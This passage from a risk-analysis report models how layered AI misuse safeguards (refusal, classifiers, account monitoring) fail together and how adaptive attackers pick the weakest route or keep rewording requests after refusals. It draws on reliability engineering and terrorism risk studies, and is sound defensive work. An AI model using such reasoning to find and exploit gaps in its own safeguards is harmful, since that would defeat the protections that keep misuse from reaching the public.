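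Suppose the developer replaces account monitoring with a reviewer who reads every conversation alongside the classifier's verdict. Working alone, this reviewer would miss 1 attempt in 10. If refusal and the classifier fail independently, as in the last column, 10 attempts a year get past both and reach the reviewer.

| Dependence | Formula | Reviewer's miss rate after the classifier has missed | Successes per year |
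|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | N | 0.10 | 1.0 |
| Low | (1 + 19N) / 20 | 0.145 | 1.5 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6N) / 7 | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| High | (1 + N) / 2 | 0.55 | 5.5 |
| Complete | 1 | 1.00 | 10 |

The formulas also limit how much protection a careful reviewer can add. The miss rate after an earlier failure is always at least 1 in 20 with low dependence and at least one half with high dependence, even for a reviewer who makes almost no mistakes when working alone. Swain and Guttmann chose these constants by judgement, so the results are rough.

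The analyst chooses a level of dependence by considering how close the two tasks are in time and place, who does them and what information they share. Ghanem notes that a reviewer who reads the machine's verdict before forming a view is no longer independent of it. Hiding the verdict until the reviewer has decided is therefore an easy way to reduce dependence, but it doesn't help against an attempt that looks innocent enough to pass both checks.

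Dependence is complete if reviewers see only the conversations that the classifier flags. They can correct false alarms, but they never see an attempt that the classifier missed. Spot checks of unflagged conversations help only in proportion to how many are read. A reviewer who reads a random 5% of them and catches 90% of the misuse in that sample still misses 95.5% of the misuse that the classifier missed.

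### Parent nodes and copulas

If the analyst knows what causes the shared failures, a Bayesian network can represent the cause as a parent node, an event with an arrow to every safeguard it affects. Suppose 10% of attempts are written in a style that is missing from the training data. Each safeguard misses 55% of the attempts in that style and 5% of the others, so its overall miss rate is still 0.1 × 0.55 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.1. Within each group of attempts, the safeguards fail independently. The chance that all three miss is

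0.1 × 0.55³ + 0.9 × 0.05³ ≈ 0.0168,

or about 17 successes a year.

The analyst needs seven numbers for this: how common the unfamiliar style is, and two miss rates for each of the three safeguards. The developer can then estimate the effect of a repair. If retraining cuts the classifier's miss rate on the unfamiliar style to 5%, its overall miss rate only halves, but successes fall from 17 a year to fewer than two.

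A copula is useful when the analyst has evidence that failures are correlated but can't name a cause. It combines separate probabilities into a joint one without changing any of them. In the most common version, the Gaussian copula, each safeguard has a hidden score for every attempt and misses the attempt if the score exceeds a cutoff. The analyst sets the cutoff so that each safeguard misses 10% of attempts, then chooses how strongly the scores correlate. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair of scores, about 1.6% of attempts, or 16 a year, get past all three safeguards.

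With three safeguards, the analyst has to estimate a correlation for each of the three pairs or assume that all three are equal. The analyst also has to choose the type of copula, and some types make simultaneous failures more common than others at the same correlation. It's also easy to enter the wrong correlation. In this example, the hidden scores have a correlation of 0.5, but the failures themselves, recorded as yes or no, have a correlation of only 0.25. An analyst who measured 0.25 in a test and used it for the scores would underestimate the risk of simultaneous failure.

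Correlations between pairs of safeguards do not determine how often all three fail. With the same correlation of 0.25 between any two safeguards' failures, the copula gives 16 successful attempts a year, the parent-node example gives 17, and a beta-factor model gives between 27 and 28. The developer should therefore count the attempts that get past all three safeguards, as well as comparing the safeguards two at a time.

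### Why separately built versions fail together

Safeguards can fail together even if their builders shared nothing. Some designers of critical systems hoped to gain reliability by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. In a classic 1985 result, Eckhardt and Lee showed that such programs would still fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, because some inputs are hard for every team.

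Let θ be the difficulty of an input, defined as the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on it. Two versions developed separately both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs, this becomes

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ.

The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so otherwise the joint failure rate exceeds the square of the average.

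The numbers from the parent-node example also apply here, except that the 10% of attempts are now hard for any safeguard. Difficulty, the probability that a safeguard misses an attempt, is 0.55 for these attempts and 0.05 for the rest. Its average is 0.1 and its variance is 0.1 × (0.55 − 0.1)² + 0.9 × (0.05 − 0.1)² = 0.0225. Two safeguards therefore both miss with probability 0.1² + 0.0225 = 0.0325, or about 33 times per 1,000 attempts. If they failed independently, the probability would be 0.01, or 10 times per 1,000 attempts.

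For two safeguards with different strengths, the variance becomes a covariance, which measures whether the same attempts are hard for both. It can be negative. Suppose the developer trains the classifier on attempts that got past refusal, so that it misses only 1% of the hard attempts but 11% of the others. Its overall miss rate is still 10%, but only 5.5 attempts per 1,000 now get past both safeguards. Littlewood and Miller made a similar point about software in 1989, showing that programs developed by deliberately different methods could fail together less often than if their failures were independent.

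Ghanem proposes measuring the effect as the ratio of the observed joint failure rate to the rate expected if the safeguards failed independently. In the case with equal miss rates, the ratio is 0.0325 / 0.01 = 3.25. A developer can get the same number by dividing the classifier's miss rate on attempts that get past refusal by its miss rate on all attempts.

### Forty-eight programs and a million tests

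In 1986, Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently, using 27 programs that students at two universities had written from one specification. The programs failed together far more often than they would have by chance. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents as the programmers. It used the original specification, for a simplified missile-defence program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Five agent systems running 23 AI models wrote 69 programs in three languages. Of these, 48 passed a screening test of 200 cases, and the researchers ran them all on the same million random inputs.

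Two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with the 115 expected if they had failed independently. Most of the faulty programs had the same geometry error. They had to check whether three points fitted inside a circle of a given size, which depends on the smallest circle containing the points. Many programs instead calculated the circle through all three, which can be much larger. Some other failures came from an ambiguous instruction about angles. An ambiguous misuse policy might similarly cause errors in every safeguard built from it.

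Failures still overlapped when programs were written by different agents or in different programming languages. Among pairs of faulty programs, 55% failed on exactly the same inputs when different agents wrote them, compared with 65% when the same agent wrote both.

Majority voting still reduced failures. Ron and colleagues formed every possible trio from the 48 programs and took each trio's majority answer. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio, and 68% of trios never failed, compared with 56% of single programs.

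The average overstates how well voting protected against the shared mistake, because one very poor program, with 10,469 failures, accounts for more than half of the single-program total, and two sound partners can outvote it. The trio results are almost exactly what we would expect if 18 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. A random trio would include at least two of those 18 about 31.3% of the time, giving an average of about 131 failures per trio. Voting made a system less likely to have the shared mistake, but the worst trios still failed on all 419 inputs.

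Safeguards have an advantage over voting programs because any one safeguard can stop an attempt. If an operator halted the system whenever three programs disagreed, the shared mistake would get through only if all three had it, as about 5% of trios would under the same assumption. But the million inputs were random, while an attacker who found one of the 419 inputs could keep using it.

### Correlated errors in different AI models

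In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined more than 350 models. In one of their two largest datasets, 71 models answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In the other, 349 models answered 12,032 different questions, and two models that were both wrong chose the same answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

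Models from the same company agreed more often, but so did more accurate models from different companies. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. Neither company had publicly described a connection, so a list based on vendors' documents would miss a link like that.

These figures do not give a beta, because Kim and colleagues measured how often wrong answers matched when both models were wrong. A safeguard only blocks an attempt or lets it through, so an event tree needs the rate at which both are wrong. Agreement could be 60% whether both models erred on 1% of questions or on 20%. The study is more relevant to testing, because developers often use one model to grade another. Kim and colleagues found that a grading model overrated less accurate models because it accepted the wrong answers it shared with them.

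Language models' forecasting errors are also correlated. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) gave 568 questions about real events to older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77. Averaging three equally accurate forecasters whose errors correlate this strongly reduces the error only about as much as averaging 1.2 independent forecasters. Replacing one model with three in SaferAI's panel of simulated experts might therefore add little. Part of the correlation arises because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. But Spiro cites earlier work that found correlations of only 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, which suggests that surprises don't fully explain the correlation among models.

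A developer choosing a classifier would like to predict shared failures before running expensive joint tests. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) tried to predict them with file compression. A compressor stores repeated patterns once, so two texts with similar patterns take up less space when compressed together. They compressed 38 models' answers to 100 open-ended prompts to calculate how different each pair of models was, then checked how often the pair made the same mistakes on ten separate benchmarks.

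Pairs that differed more shared fewer mistakes. After allowing for ability and similarity of meaning, the average rank correlation between difference and shared error was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), and it was negative on all ten benchmarks. The effect is modest. On a scale where zero is chance, shared error fell from 0.167 among the most similar pairs to 0.086 among the most different, which is still above chance. The method could help a developer shortlist classifiers, but it could not replace the joint test.

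### How the baseline changes the correlation

Every claim that models fail together too often depends on a baseline for how often independent models would fail together. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the two question sets that Kim and colleagues had used, but added the difficulty of each question to the baseline. Much of the apparent correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. Nikhil Garg worked on both papers, so he was partly revising his own result.

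The measured correlation also depends on which models are compared. Jo and colleagues had to infer each question's difficulty from the models' answers. When they included only OpenAI models, almost no correlation remained, because any question that all of them got wrong counted as hard. The correlation among the OpenAI models reappeared when they added models from other companies, some of which could answer those questions. If a developer's models are so alike that they fail on the same questions, comparing only those models could therefore make their failures look independent. Jo and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently flexible baseline can explain any pattern of agreement as independent.

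The choice of baseline doesn't change how many attacks succeed. In the Eckhardt–Lee example, the two safeguards fail independently among hard attempts and among easy ones, so a baseline that includes difficulty would show no excess correlation. About 33 attempts in 1,000 still get past both. An event tree can either use that joint rate directly or multiply the miss rates separately for hard and easy attempts. The lack of correlation after adjusting for difficulty doesn't justify multiplying the overall miss rates, which would give only 10 in 1,000.

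The baseline matters when the developer chooses a remedy. If certain attempts are hard for every language model to detect, buying a classifier from another company will help little. A safeguard that relies on different evidence, such as payment records or account history, is a better choice. If only models from one family miss those attempts, a classifier from another family may be enough. The developer can find out which is true by running the attempts that beat its current safeguards through models from several unrelated families.

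## Modelling an attacker who chooses the route

A developer that has measured how often its safeguards fail together still has to estimate what kinds of attempt will reach them, which depends on what attackers choose. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) faced the same problem with bioterrorism. A 2004 presidential directive required it to assess the threat from biological weapons every two years, to help the government decide which defences to pay for. DHS adopted the event tree from reactor safety, and in 2006 it completed the Bioterrorism Risk Assessment, a computer model that ranked 28 biological agents, including anthrax, by the number of deaths expected from each.

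### Terrorists as random events

A committee of the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, reviewed the model in 2008. One chapter of the review, *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, describes a tree with 17 stages. Twelve were choices by the terrorists, such as how often to attack, what kind of target to hit and which agent to use. The other five were chances for the authorities to detect or stop the attack. The stages allowed about a billion combinations, although many paths ended early because the terrorists failed or the authorities intervened.

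For every stage, DHS asked experts how probable each option was. The program then drew 500 sets of probabilities from the experts' ranges for each agent and solved the tree with each set. DHS therefore modelled a terrorist's choice of target the way a reactor model represents a pump's failure to start, as an event with a probability assigned in advance.

The committee's main objection was that terrorists make choices to achieve an aim. The probability that an adversary takes a particular course, it wrote, "should be an output of analysis, not an input". Suppose scientists discovered that one of the 28 agents was much deadlier than anyone had thought. Terrorists who wanted to kill as many people as possible would become more likely to use it. In the DHS model, the probability that they chose it would stay the same until someone asked the experts for new estimates.

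The experts could have allowed for the terrorists' aims in their answers, but only by working through the whole decision, from the choice of agent to the final death toll, before giving a probability for the first step. The committee found no evidence that they did this.

The committee also found clear errors, including one in the stage that covered repeated attacks. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, and the group continues until the authorities stop it, the expected number of attacks is 1 / (1 − λ), or 10 when λ is 0.9. DHS's original formula gave 1.25, and its corrected formula gave 91. The committee thought the stage was misconceived anyway, because both sides would behave differently after a first attack and the rest of the tree would be out of date.

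DHS also divided every result by the total risk, so the 28 figures added up to 1. A new detector that cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any of the published figures. Officials could see which agent ranked highest, but not how much any defence would reduce the risk. The committee recommended against basing decisions on the model until DHS had corrected its faults, because the rankings were probably biased by an amount that no one could determine.

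### Three ways to calculate the attacker's choice

The review proposed three replacements. In each, the analyst estimates what the attacker can do and what each attack would achieve, then calculates which attack the attacker would choose. Another chapter, the National Academies' *Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, compares the three.

The smallest change is to turn the event tree into a decision tree. The analyst replaces each random event that stands for a terrorist's choice with a decision node, where the terrorist takes the best option. Detection and technical failure stay random, because the terrorist cannot control them. The analyst then works backwards from the end of the tree, calculating the expected damage of each option and keeping the largest value at every decision node.

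Suppose terrorists can choose between agent X, which has a 10% chance of working and would kill 1,000 people if it did, and agent Y, which has a 40% chance of working and would kill 200. The expected deaths are 100 for X and 80 for Y, so the terrorists choose X. If the government buys a treatment that halves the deaths from X, the expected deaths from X fall to 50 and the terrorists switch to Y. The treatment therefore reduces expected deaths from 100 to 80. An analyst who had fixed the probability that the terrorists choose X at 1 would have predicted a fall to 50 and overestimated the benefit by a factor of 2.5.

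This approach would have let DHS keep most of its work on the stages of an attack and use commercial software. The committee also wanted to delete the stages for attack frequency and repeated attacks, which required the most doubtful estimates. The tree could still rank agents and compare defences, but it would no longer give the number of attacks per year.

The second proposal is defender-attacker-defender optimisation. Brown, Carlyle and Wood, in *Optimizing Department of Homeland Security Defense Investments*, describe three steps. The government invests in defences that are too large to hide, the attacker sees them and chooses the most damaging attack, and the government responds with whatever it has bought. In symbols, the government chooses a defence d to solve

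min over d, max over a, min over m of [damage(d, a) − reduction(d, a, m)],

where a is the attack and m is the response afterwards.

In their numerical example, a government with a budget of 3 units does best to buy a defence that leaves three possible attacks. It must then choose between two responses before it knows exactly which attack has occurred.

| Attack | Damage with no response | With response 1 | With response 2 |
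|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Second | 8 | 7 | 6 |
| Third | 7 | 6 | 7 |

If the government always used response 1, the attacker would choose the second attack and cause 7 units of damage. If it always used response 2, the attacker would choose the third attack and also cause 7. Splitting its effort equally between the responses limits the damage from either attack to 6.5 units. The attacker can guarantee 6.5 by choosing the second and third attacks with probability ½ each, so neither side can do better. The calculation gives the probabilities of the three attacks as 0, ½ and ½, so experts don't have to estimate them.

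The same calculation shows how a larger budget reduces expected damage, from 10 with no budget to 9 with a budget of 2, 6.5 with a budget of 3 and 3.5 with a budget of 5. These figures describe the worst that a well-informed attacker could do, so neither they nor the probability of one half should be read as forecasts of what real terrorists will do. The model also assumes that the attacker wants to maximise the same damage that the government wants to minimise. If the attacker has a different goal, expected damage will be no higher than these figures.

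The third proposal comes from Banks and Anderson's *Combining Game Theory and Risk Analysis in Counterterrorism*, which uses smallpox as its example. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what someone else chooses. The analyst draws up a table with a row for each defence, a column for each attack and an estimated cost in every cell. Because those costs are uncertain, the program fills in the table at random many times, solves the game each time and counts how often each defence is best. If one defence is best in 520 of 1,000 games and another in 480, officials learn that the choice is close, which a single table of averages would not show. The committee noted that the method did not yet help to divide a budget among several defences, and that nobody knew how long it would take to run on a problem of realistic size.

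### What the attacker can find out

All three replacements still require the analyst to decide what the attacker knows. *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* (Brown and Cox, 2011) gives a small example in which the defender's best choice depends on what the attacker knows. Gerald Brown also worked on the optimisation model.

Suppose an attacker can carry out plan A or plan B, but not both. Both sides know that A has a 0.3 chance of success and B a 0.6 chance. A successful attack on an undefended target kills 1 million people. The defender can protect either one target heavily or both lightly. Heavy protection would reduce the deaths from a successful attack to 0.1 million, and light protection would reduce them to 0.2 million. The defences do not make success less likely, and the attacker cares only about succeeding, so they do not affect the choice of plan.

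If the attacker can learn nothing more before acting, B is the obvious choice. Protecting B heavily gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 million lives, compared with 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 million for protecting both lightly.

Now suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. There is a 0.6 chance that it will, in which case the attacker chooses B and succeeds. Otherwise the attacker tries A, which works 0.3 of the time, so the chance of a successful attack through A is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Protecting B heavily now gives an expected loss of 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.12 × 1 = 0.18 million, because A is undefended. Protecting both lightly gives (0.6 + 0.12) × 0.2 = 0.144 million, which is now the better choice.

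The third column below covers an attacker who can research both plans, chooses A if both would work, and does not attack if neither would.

| Expected loss (millions of lives) | No research possible | Can learn whether B will work | Can learn whether each will work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Protect A heavily | 0.600 | 0.612 | 0.450 |
| Protect B heavily | 0.060 | 0.180 | 0.342 |
| Protect both lightly | 0.120 | 0.144 | 0.144 |

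A defender who has no idea which column applies can compare the worst figure in each row (0.612, 0.342 and 0.144). Protecting both lightly has the smallest worst figure, so it is the robust choice, the one that limits the loss in the worst case. If the attacker turns out to be unable to do research, the defender has given up 0.06 million lives' worth of protection by being cautious.

An analyst needs to know only whether an attacker's research could make them switch routes, because it doesn't matter otherwise. Suppose research could revise the chance for B to 0.4 or 0.8, and the chance for A to 0.25 or 0.35. The attacker would choose B whatever the results, because even 0.4 is higher than 0.35, so the defender should protect B heavily, as in the first column.

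Brown and Cox also say that the risk to the defender is lowest when the attacker can research both plans, because the attacker then sometimes gives up, but their own numbers contradict this. An attacker with full information attacks only 72% of the time, but it drops only attacks that would have failed, and every attack it makes succeeds. An attacker with no information always attacks and succeeds 60% of the time. If the defender makes the best choice in each case, the expected loss is 0.144 million when the attacker has full information and 0.06 million when it has none.

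### Whether conditional probabilities are enough

Brown and Cox were replying to *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (Ezell, Bennett and colleagues, 2010), which had defended event trees against the committee's criticism. Ezell and colleagues agreed that terrorists adapt, but argued that every probability is conditional on what the analyst knows, whether the risk is terrorism, an earthquake or a reactor. They said analysts should estimate the probabilities from current defences and what is known of the terrorists' intentions, then estimate them again when the defences change.

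They also pointed out that governments already rely on judgements about what adversaries will do, usually in words that hide disagreement. In 1951, American intelligence analysts called an attack on Yugoslavia a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, one of the officials responsible, had meant a 65% chance, while the State Department had understood something much lower. When Kent asked his colleagues what they had meant, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. The analysts had to estimate the odds whether or not they wrote down a number.

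The two-plan example is a good test of this defence. Let q be the defender's probability that the attacker can learn whether B will work. The attacker chooses A with probability 0.4q, and the expected losses are

- protecting B heavily: 0.06 + 0.12q;
- protecting both lightly: 0.12 + 0.024q.

The two are equal when q, the probability that the attacker can do the research, is 0.625. A defender who thinks q is higher than this should protect both targets, and otherwise should protect only B. Ezell and colleagues are therefore right that ordinary conditional probabilities can handle the problem. The earlier answer was wrong because it left the attacker's research out of the conditions.

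An attacker's research changes the chance that the chosen attack succeeds as well as the choice of attack, so the analyst has to revise both sets of probabilities in the tree. It is easy to revise only the choice. Suppose experts correctly say that an attacker who can research B will choose A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. If the analyst combines these with the original chances of success, the result is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.48. The true chance of a successful attack is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 1 = 0.72, because an attacker who has checked B uses it only when it will work.

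Estimating again after every change in the defences also takes a lot of work. If the government can buy any combination of ten defences, the experts would need to judge the terrorists' reaction to each of 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations. With a decision tree or an optimisation model, the analyst only has to run the program again.

Publishing a risk estimate can change what an attacker does, a difficulty that doesn't arise with reactors. Brown and Cox describe experts who rank five possible attacks from most to least likely. An attacker who has seen the ranking might avoid the top two, expecting strong defences there, and the bottom two, expecting them to fail. The attacker would then choose the middle one, and a revised ranking with that attack at the top would be wrong as well. Another attacker might choose whichever attack the experts thought most likely to succeed, so that even a random ranking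 would prove correct. Keeping the estimate secret prevents this but does not solve the research problem.

The dispute is therefore mostly about practice. An expert who fully understood the attacker's position could supply correct probabilities for an event tree. The committee argues that people can seldom do this in their heads for a dozen linked choices, and the slip from 0.72 to 0.48 suggests that even two choices can cause errors.

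### Simulating the attacker's decision

Game theory avoids direct guesses about the attacker, but usually by assuming that each side knows the other's aims and beliefs. Rios and Rios Insua, in *Adversarial Risk Analysis for Counterterrorism Modeling*, consider this unrealistic for terrorism, where both sides hide what they know. Their middle course, adversarial risk analysis, produces a probability for each attack from the defender's uncertainty about the attacker:

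1. The defender gives a range for each thing that matters to the attacker, such as how much a success is worth and how likely the attacker thinks it is.
2. A program draws one value from each range, which gives a fully described attacker.
3. It calculates that attacker's best option.
4. It repeats the draw many times, and the share of simulated attackers who choose an option becomes the probability of that option.

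Their example concerns undercover marshals on aircraft. A terrorist group must decide whether to attempt a hijacking without knowing if marshals are on board. In one draw, the group might value a successful hijacking at 80 points and doing nothing at 15, think there is a 50% chance of marshals, and put its chance of success at 0.25 with marshals and 0.75 without. Its average chance of success is 0.5, so a hijacking is worth 40 points and the group attacks. In another draw, it might value success at 70 and doing nothing at 20, be 90% sure of marshals, and put its chances at 0.1 with them and 0.6 without. The average is then 0.15, so a hijacking is worth 10.5 points and the group does not attack.

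The defender doesn't need a precise probability of attack. On the scale that Rios and Rios Insua give the defender, putting marshals on all flights scores 80 if nobody attacks and 72 on average if somebody does. Leaving them off scores 100 and 28 respectively. Marshals are therefore worthwhile if the probability of an attack exceeds about 31%. If the simulated probability is 60%, the ranges could be badly wrong without changing the decision.

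The hardest input to estimate is the attacker's opinion of the defender. To estimate how likely the terrorists think marshals are, the defender must consider how they see the defender's problem, including what they think the defender believes about them, and so on indefinitely. Rios and Rios Insua stop at the level where the defender has no more information, use a deliberately vague range there, and check whether the result depends on it.

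Rios and Rios Insua assume that each simulated attacker picks the best option. Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Seth Guikema had earlier suggested making the probability of each attack proportional to its value to the attacker, so that an attack worth 40 points would be twice as likely as one worth 20. Rios and Rios Insua object that a rational attacker would always choose the attack worth 40. This objection is sound for an attacker who knows the values, but the proportional rule may still describe a large group of attackers better, since some will be misinformed or copy what a friend did.

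These inputs are all still judgements, but using them has two advantages over asking experts for an attack probability. People can check them against evidence, such as what captured documents or online forums reveal about attackers' aims, and the analyst can model different defences without consulting the experts again.

### Three routes to the same assistant

The hosted assistant from the earlier sections gives attackers similar choices. Suppose they can reach it by three routes, with these invented chances of success per attempt:

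- the developer's own app, where all three safeguards are active: 0.001;
- the programming interface for software companies, where the monitoring is weaker: 0.01;
- another company's product built on the same model, with no account monitoring: 0.05.

In a year, 1,000 attackers each make one attempt. If they choose routes at random, the average chance of success is (0.001 + 0.01 + 0.05) / 3 ≈ 0.02, and about 20 succeed. If they all know the best route, about 50 succeed. Under the proportional rule, 82% use the third route and about 43 succeed.

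The developer can now test two repairs. The first adds monitoring to the other company's product and reduces the third route's chance from 0.05 to 0.005. The second reduces the interface's chance from 0.01 to 0.001.

| Successes per year | Attackers choose at random | Half know the best route | All know the best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | 20 | 35 | 50 |
| Repair the other company's product | 5 | 8 | 10 |
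| Repair the interface | 17 | 34 | 50 |
| Both repairs | 2 | 4 | 5 |

In the case shown in the last column, the developer's records would contain attempts only on the third route before any repair. After the first repair, the interface is the easiest way in, so the attackers move to it and 10 succeed. An analyst who assumed that they would stay on the third route would predict only 1,000 × 0.005 = 5 successes. Reducing the third route's chance of success from 0.05 to 0.01 would have achieved just as much, because below 0.01 nobody who knows the alternatives uses that route.

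The value of a repair also depends on the other repairs. Strengthening the interface alone does nothing against well-informed attackers, since none of them use it, but doing so after the first repair halves the number of successful attacks. A developer who judged each repair separately against last year's attempts would reject strengthening the interface both before and after the first repair, because none of those attempts used that route.

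The middle column is a very simple adversarial risk analysis with two kinds of attacker. The developer has to estimate what share of attackers know the best route, but in this example the repairs rank the same whatever the share. More thorough versions could also model what each kind of attacker wants, how much time they have and which products they can access.

The route with the highest chance of success per attempt is not always the best one, because some routes take longer to try. If an attempt through the other company's product took 20 hours of preparation and an attempt through the interface took one, an attacker with 20 hours could try the interface 20 times. If those attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18, well above the 0.05 for a single attempt through the other product. The attempts would be independent only if the attacker changed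 the approach each time, but analysts should still compare routes by the chance of success for a given amount of effort.

Attackers look for weak links in other networks too. The National Academies describe how terrorists got a bomb onto Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988 by checking in a bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security. The bag was transferred to Pan American aircraft in Frankfurt and London. Staff at both airports didn't inspect it because they assumed that staff in Malta had done so. Stricter checks on passengers boarding in London would not have stopped the bomb. If an AI developer relies on other companies to screen their own users, the company with the weakest screening determines how well the model is protected.

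Publishing the details of a defence can push attackers to other routes, which helps only if those routes are at least as well defended. Brown and colleagues give a rule for defences that take effect after an attack begins. If attackers would choose the same route whether or not they knew about the defence, the defender has no reason to hide it and may deter some of them by announcing it. If the defence is unusually strong on one route, secrecy may keep attackers on that route. They regard this second part as a conjecture that needs more research.

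### Past success rates and skilled attackers

A developer without an estimate for each route may use past success rates instead. These can lead it to make the wrong repair if skilled and unskilled attackers chose different routes. Brown and Cox give this invented record of past attacks.

| Successes / attempts | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|
| Skilled attackers | 500 / 1,000 (50%) | 10 / 11 (91%) |
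| Ordinary attackers | 5 / 100 (5%) | 100 / 1,000 (10%) |
| All attackers | 505 / 1,100 (46%) | 110 / 1,011 (11%) |

B is easier than A for both skilled and ordinary attackers. The overall success rate is higher for A because skilled attackers have mostly chosen it, so a defender who sees only the bottom row will conclude that A is four times as vulnerable as B. If the defender strengthens A, everyone moves to B, and the success rate for each group at B stays the same, total successes rise from 615 to about 1,029.

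Brown and Cox's figure for skilled attackers on plan B comes from only 11 attempts, so a real defender should be cautious about it. As a remedy, a developer can easily separate its records by signs of skill, such as whether an attempt uses a published bypass or a new one, and compare the routes within each group before deciding which one to strengthen.

Attackers also choose when to act. In another of Brown and Cox's examples, an attacker waits until the chance of success reaches a chosen threshold. Suppose the chance varies from day to day and is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. An attacker with a threshold of 0.5 acts on half of all days and succeeds 75% of the time. Against the same defences, an attacker with a threshold of 0.9 acts on one day in ten and succeeds 95% of the time. A developer who measures the success rate of impatient users will therefore underestimate the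 success rate of someone who waits for a new model with a fresh weakness.

### How attempts grow with the chance of success

So far the number of attackers has stayed at 1,000. In practice more people are likely to try something that works, a link that SaferAI left out of its cyberattack models. A simple way to include it is

attempts = 1,000 × (p / 0.05)ᵉ,

where p is the chance of success on the best route and e measures how strongly attackers respond. If e is 0, the number of attempts never changes. If e is 1, doubling the chance of success doubles the number of attempts. Successes are attempts multiplied by p, so with e at 1, doubling p produces four times as many.

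| Chance of success on the best route | Successes if e = 0 | Successes if e = 0.5 | Successes if e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 10 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 0.05 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.10 | 100 | 141 | 200 |

The first row shows the result of repairing the other company's product when every attacker is well informed. The analyst who ignored both effects predicted 5 successes. Attackers who switch routes raise the figure to 10, and attackers who lose interest reduce it to 4.5 if e is 0.5. The analyst's prediction is then almost right, but only because the two omissions nearly cancel. They would not cancel if the chance of success rose. A new bypass that doubled it to 0.10 would produce up to 200 successes a year, but a tree with a fixed number of attempts would predict 100.

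A developer can roughly estimate e from its own history. If the chance of success doubled after someone published a bypass, and attempts rose from 1,000 to 1,300 over a comparable period, then 2ᵉ = 1.3 and e is about 0.38. This figure can be wrong because the developer counts only the attempts it notices, newcomers may need months to hear about a bypass, and publicity can attract people who are merely curious. Until there are several such episodes to compare, it is better to calculate the total for values of e from 0 to 1 and see whether the choice of repair changes.

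Attackers who give up on one developer's assistant may turn to a competitor's, or to a model they can download and run without safeguards. The developer's own event tree would count that as a successful defence. A regulator estimating harm to the public would treat the other models as further routes in the same tree. Strengthening one assistant reduces the total harm only to the extent that the alternatives are harder to use or less capable.

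## Measuring safeguards against attackers who learn

The three-route example assumed that every attempt had a fixed chance of success. In practice, an attacker whose first request fails can reword it and try again, and usually learns something from each refusal. An event tree needs the probability that the attacker succeeds before giving up, which the most commonly published safeguard tests do not measure.

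### Why a block rate is not a branch probability

Evaluators usually send the model a fixed set of harmful requests and count how many it refuses. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about a new model's safeguards, gives a typical result. Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in OpenAI's tests of attempts to get around its cyber rules, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The share it did not refuse, 0.085, may be the wrong probability for the branch "refusal misses the attempt" when attackers learn.

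That 8.5% is a share of requests that OpenAI selected in advance, whereas an attacker chooses each request after seeing how the earlier ones failed. Someone who needs only one answer can stop at the first success, so 8.5% is probably much too low an estimate of their chance of succeeding. It could be too high for an attack that takes 30 answers, because if the requests that get through all concern trivial points, hardly anyone will complete the attack. A developer can also improve the score by training the model on the wordings in the test set, which may do little to stop new ones.

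A fixed set of test requests can even rank models misleadingly. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of harmful requests sent through the programming interface, compared with 96.34% for Claude Opus 5, even though Fable 5.1's cyber safeguards block more. Most of the gap came from questions about illegal drugs, and Anthropic ran the test without the extra safeguards it uses in production.

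Fixed sets are still useful for comparing two versions of one safeguard and for checking that an update hasn't reopened an old bypass. OpenAI does this by rerunning the bypasses from earlier rounds of testing.

### Turning effort into a probability

A better measure is the effort an attacker needs for a first success. The branch probability is then the share of attackers willing to put in that much effort. Suppose a bypass takes 40 hours to find and 5% of attackers would persist that long. The branch probability is 0.05, whether the fixed test showed a block rate of 90% or 99.9%.

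If the testers had to get past refusal, the classifier and monitoring together, this one number replaces all three branches. Multiplying it by the separate miss rates would count the safeguards twice. The initiating event also changes from a single attempt to a person who starts trying. If the hosted assistant's 1,000 attempts a year come from 100 people, the tree should start with 100 people, about five of whom get through.

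The 5% is harder to estimate than the 40 hours. A developer can see how long users keep trying after the safeguards first block them, but most of those users are probably less determined than someone planning serious harm.

Treating 40 hours as a fixed price also hides the role of luck. Suppose instead that attackers find a bypass at a steady rate of 0.025 per hour, so that the average is still 40 hours, and give up at a steady rate of 0.075 per hour, so that about 5% are still willing to continue after 40 hours. The chance of succeeding before giving up is

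0.025 / (0.025 + 0.075) = 0.25.

This is five times the earlier answer, although the average effort and the 5% are the same, because many people who would have quit after a few hours happen to succeed first. A developer should therefore record how long each tester took, as well as the average.

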